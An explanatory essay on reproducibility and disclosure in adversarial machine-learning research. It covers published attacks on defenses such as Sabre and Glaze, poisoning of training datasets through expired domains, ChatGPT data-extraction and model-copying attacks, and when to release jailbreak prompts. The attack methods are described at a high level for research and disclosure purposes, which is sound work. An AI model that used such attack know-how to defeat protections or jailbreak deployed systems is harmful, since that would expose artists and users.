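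The evaluator should run the check on the saved files, because saving can change an image. JPEG compression alters pixel values, so it can undo an attack or push an image over the budget. Rounding to whole 8-bit levels sometimes does the same. Each file also needs the image's test-set index so the checker can fetch the original independently.

Saved inputs can refute a robustness claim but not support one, so anyone claiming robustness has to release the attack code too. For a randomized defense, the record also has to include the number of attempts per image. Saved inputs do little to resolve a dispute if the two sides have different models, as in the one over adversarial logit pairing, so the evaluator should also publish a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

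| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Measure the changes and check the model's answers |
| Checkpoint and its hash | Confirm that everyone is testing the same weights |
| The threat model in the original claim | Decide whether a success counts |
| Attack code at a fixed version, with all settings | Repeat the attack, improve it or try it on other models |
| Library versions and hardware | Trace a different result to the software |
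| Random seeds and results from several runs | Distinguish a real difference from chance |
| Every deviation from the paper | Judge whether a copy represents the original defense |

A seed fixes a program's random choices, but the same seed can give slightly different results on another graphics card. The spread over several runs is therefore more informative than a single repeatable result.

Failed attempts are also worth recording. Tramèr and colleagues complained that earlier attack papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, so readers could not learn how the researchers had found it. Their paper describes each evaluation from the first reading of the defense to the last attack, and they released the code for all their attacks.

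### Contacting the authors

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples. The developers could then test the attack on their own copy of the defense, which would reveal any error in the evaluators' setup. One group did not reply, and the rest accepted the results.

Contact of this kind is mainly a check for mistakes. In computer security, it also lets the people responsible for a system repair it before attackers learn of the flaw. Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, describe such notice as effectively required for security papers that find vulnerabilities. But only four of the 19 privacy papers in their sample reported notifying the responsible parties.

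Research on adversarial examples started without a rule about when to publish attacks. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) recalls that hardly anyone used machine learning models in 2018, so there were no users to protect by delaying publication. Carlini and colleagues told the inventors of the defenses what they had found, made sure their own papers contained no errors, and published.

Sometimes the two sides cannot agree on what the defense is. After Carlini broke the second version of Sabre, the filtering defense with the faulty line in its evaluation code, its inventors replied that it needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes sending six emails in six weeks without getting the new code or a description of the change. An appeal to the conference's program chairs did not help. Carlini published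 the account on May 6, two weeks before the conference, and promised to update it. When the code arrived about three weeks later, Carlini broke that version too and added a dated note to the account.

The inventors had left the rounding component out of the paper for lack of space and because, they said, it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini answers that if the defense fails without the component, the paper should have described it. His argument is sound, but an evaluator can avoid many such disputes by stating exactly which version of the code the attack broke. A later version then needs its own test, and the outcome of that test doesn't change the first result.

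Evaluators have to correct their own work in the same way, as with the erratum on stochastic activation pruning and the corrected attack on the multi-resolution ensemble. Dated corrections let readers see which number to cite.

### The dispute over Glaze

Glaze is a free program from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago. Artists run it on their pictures before posting them online, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong style. The artist adds the adversarial change and the opponent tries to remove it, which reverses the usual roles.

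Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, give the method. Let x be the artwork, Ω(x, T) a version that another program has repainted in a different style T, and E the part of the generator that turns a picture into a list of features. Glaze searches for the change δ that minimizes

‖ E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T)) ‖²

while keeping the visible difference between x + δ and x below a limit. A charcoal portrait can then look unchanged to people although its features resemble those of an abstract painting.

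The formula is public but the code is not. Zhao explains on Glaze's website that the group withheld it to make adaptive attacks harder.

The first published attack on Glaze, IMPRESS, came out in 2023. It relies on a glazed picture changing more than an ordinary one when the generator's autoencoder compresses and rebuilds it. IMPRESS adjusts the picture until that change is small, to try to recover the original features. Its inventors gave their code to the Glaze team and discussed the attack with them before the team published its response.

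Shan and colleagues ran the IMPRESS code and found that it worked less well on two living artists than the original results for Monet and Van Gogh suggested. The generator could already reproduce the famous painters' styles before the attack. IMPRESS also blurred unglazed pictures and left artifacts in smooth styles. The evidence on imitation is a set of sample pictures for four artists, without ratings, so it shows that the attack can fail but not how often.

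Saved files are less useful for settling disputes here than they are for a classifier, because someone has to judge whether a generated picture successfully imitates an artist. An automatic measure used in earlier work checks only whether the picture belongs to the right genre, and a very poor cubist painting still counts as cubist. The Glaze team also used this measure until October 2023. Human judges are better, but Shan and colleagues point out that ordinary paid raters often lack the expertise and that professional artists are expensive.

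The second attack led to the public quarrel. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr tested Glaze and two similar tools. The Glaze team could not share its code, so the researchers used the released Windows program. Their attack, "noisy upscaling", adds a large amount of random noise to a picture and has a diffusion model fill in what the noise covered. They sent their findings to Zhao's group before publishing.

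The Glaze team thanked the researchers for the rigorous testing and the advance notice. It first tested its own re-implementation of the attack. After receiving the original code, it added those results to its page and acknowledged that the original produced better pictures. Some of the damage to pictures in the first tests had therefore come from the team's re-implementation. The team confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of the protection of Glaze 1 and had some effect on Glaze 2.0, but said that it often spoiled faces, textures and high-contrast art. It then released a modified version, Glaze 2.1.

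By that point the two sides agreed on much of the evidence and disagreed mostly about how to act on it. The Glaze team took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none. It replied that virus scanners and spam filters are valuable despite being imperfect, and that artists are being harmed now and are willing to glaze their pictures again after each update.

Replying to criticism Zhao posted on a Discord server with 15,000 members, Carlini argues that an update comes too late for pictures already online, because an imitator can download them today and wait for an attack. Waiting for Glaze 2.1 before publishing the attack would only have let more artists post pictures with a protection the researchers knew was weak.

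Carlini is right that a new version of Glaze cannot protect pictures someone has already copied, whereas a new virus scanner protects the same computer as the old one. Glaze's website warns that a future method could expose art that was previously protected. The tool may still stop imitators who won't take the trouble to remove its changes. The number of such imitators would settle the argument, but neither side measures it in its published case.

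The secrecy seems to have achieved little against this attack, which needs no knowledge of how Glaze works. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense may keep a small secret, such as a key, if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it. Glaze's method cannot easily be replaced, because it has already been applied to millions of published pictures. Closed code might still hinder attacks that need gradients, but it also made the protection harder for outsiders to test. In 2025 the University of Cambridge announced that an international group had found critical weaknesses in Glaze and a companion tool, NightShade, which together had almost nine million downloads.

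### Claims written as code: robust-ml.org

Many disputes start because a paper leaves its threat model vague. The site robust-ml.org, launched in 2018, was meant to prevent this by having authors state the threat model in machine-readable form.

Its Python package, robustml, defines one interface for defenses and another for attacks. The inventor of a defense writes a model object that includes the threat model under which the defense is supposed to be secure. An attacker writes an attack object, and a shared function runs the attack against the model. The stated aim was to make it easy to publish "specific, testable claims". The website listed these claims next to evaluations by outsiders, so readers could compare them.

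The format was good, but the site ran no attacks of its own, so a new defense could be listed without any evaluation. Croce and colleagues explain that the site depended entirely on evaluations from the community, which came too rarely to keep the overview current.

Few people were available to fill those gaps. Carlini claims to have coauthored more attacks on these defenses than the rest of the field combined, and in May 2024 he publicly offered to buy dinner for whoever was first to break the next such defense at a leading security conference. Writing an adaptive attack can take days, and adding the result to a website earns little credit. RobustBench depends less on volunteers because its AutoAttack results give every entry a usable number even if no outsider submits a stronger attack.

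### How collections decay

A collection can become unusable even if nobody changes its files. Download links break when authors move to another university, installers stop supporting the old libraries that the code needs, and companies retire the language models that the attacks targeted.

Old links can also become a security risk. Carlini describes an attack that involves buying expired web domains that once hosted images for public training datasets. The new owner can serve different images to anyone who downloads the dataset, and the attack cost less than $100. The researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, who added integrity checks before the paper appeared. A checkpoint on an abandoned site carries the same risk. Publishing a hash protects against this if the evaluator verifies the file's hash before opening it.

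Sometimes the host of a ranking closes it. Papers with Code, which started in 2018, linked papers to their code and collected benchmark results. According to CodeSOTA, a site that presents itself as a replacement, Meta shut it down on July 24 and 25, 2025. The live rankings and their API disappeared, and visitors were redirected to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

The records survived because the data had an open license. According to Coursera, the collection covers more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 rankings. But a frozen robustness ranking becomes more misleading over time because it leaves out new attacks that break the defenses it lists. In June 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face described an attempt to revive the service, in which AI agents read papers and built the rankings while Rogge alone checked the results. Even if the numbers are copied accurately, a robustness ranking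 compiled from papers tends to put the most overstated claims at the top unless someone has attacked the models again.

Several precautions keep a collection usable for longer. Pinning versions records the exact release of every library, so later users know what to install, but those releases may no longer be available. A container stores the libraries themselves, along with most of the operating system, in one package. However, it usually relies on the host machine's graphics driver, and old libraries may not support new graphics cards. Mirroring checkpoints at two or more independent hosts protects against the loss of one site.

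None of these precautions corrects an error. A container preserves any bugs in an attack, and pinning Foolbox to a release before 2.4.0 keeps its wrong gradients for PyTorch models. It is probably best to keep the original environment for reproducing the old result and a maintained version of the defense for new attacks. An automatic test can compare the two on a few saved images whenever someone updates the code.

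Researchers can't put a commercial language model in the container, so they can save only the prompts and replies. These are weaker evidence than saved images because readers have to trust that the model gave those replies. Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating the experiment on a model with public weights.

### Open or withheld attack code

Publishing an attack on a research paper's image classifier seldom endangers anyone. But a jailbreak may work on a product that many people use, so whoever finds one has to decide what to release and when.

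Carlini decides when to publish an attack based on whether anyone can repair the flaw. When researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT, OpenAI had 90 days to fix the problem before they published the attack. Another attack copied part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI changed its interface before publication. Another group discovered this second attack independently and published it a week later, so it would not have stayed secret for long. If nobody can repair the flaw, Carlini prefers to publish at once so that people stop relying on the broken protection.

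Jailbreaks fit this scheme imperfectly. A provider can block one prompt quickly, but the underlying weakness may last through several models. If the weights are public, the developer cannot recall copies people already have. Carlini's argument for publishing quickly is also weaker for jailbreaks, because an artist who learns that Glaze fails can stop posting pictures, whereas a victim of language model misuse gains nothing from reading about the jailbreak. Early publication mainly helps developers, who can test their next model before releasing it.

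Withholding only the code gives limited protection if the paper describes the attack fully, because AI agents can often rebuild an attack from the text alone, as those in Jailbreak Foundry did. Code still helps attackers reproduce complicated methods, but it helps honest evaluators just as much, and only the evaluators need a faithful copy.

Withholding the working prompts protects more, because anyone can paste a prompt into a chat window. But others need the prompts and full replies to check the claim, and a short excerpt can mislead, as with the Scots Gaelic jailbreak.

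Many jailbreak researchers kept their prompts private, while JailbreakBench publishes them. For a flaw that a provider can fix, a short delay followed by full release keeps most of the benefits of both. During the delay, the researchers can give the complete record to an independent evaluator and publish a hash of it, which later proves that they did not change the evidence after the provider repaired the model.
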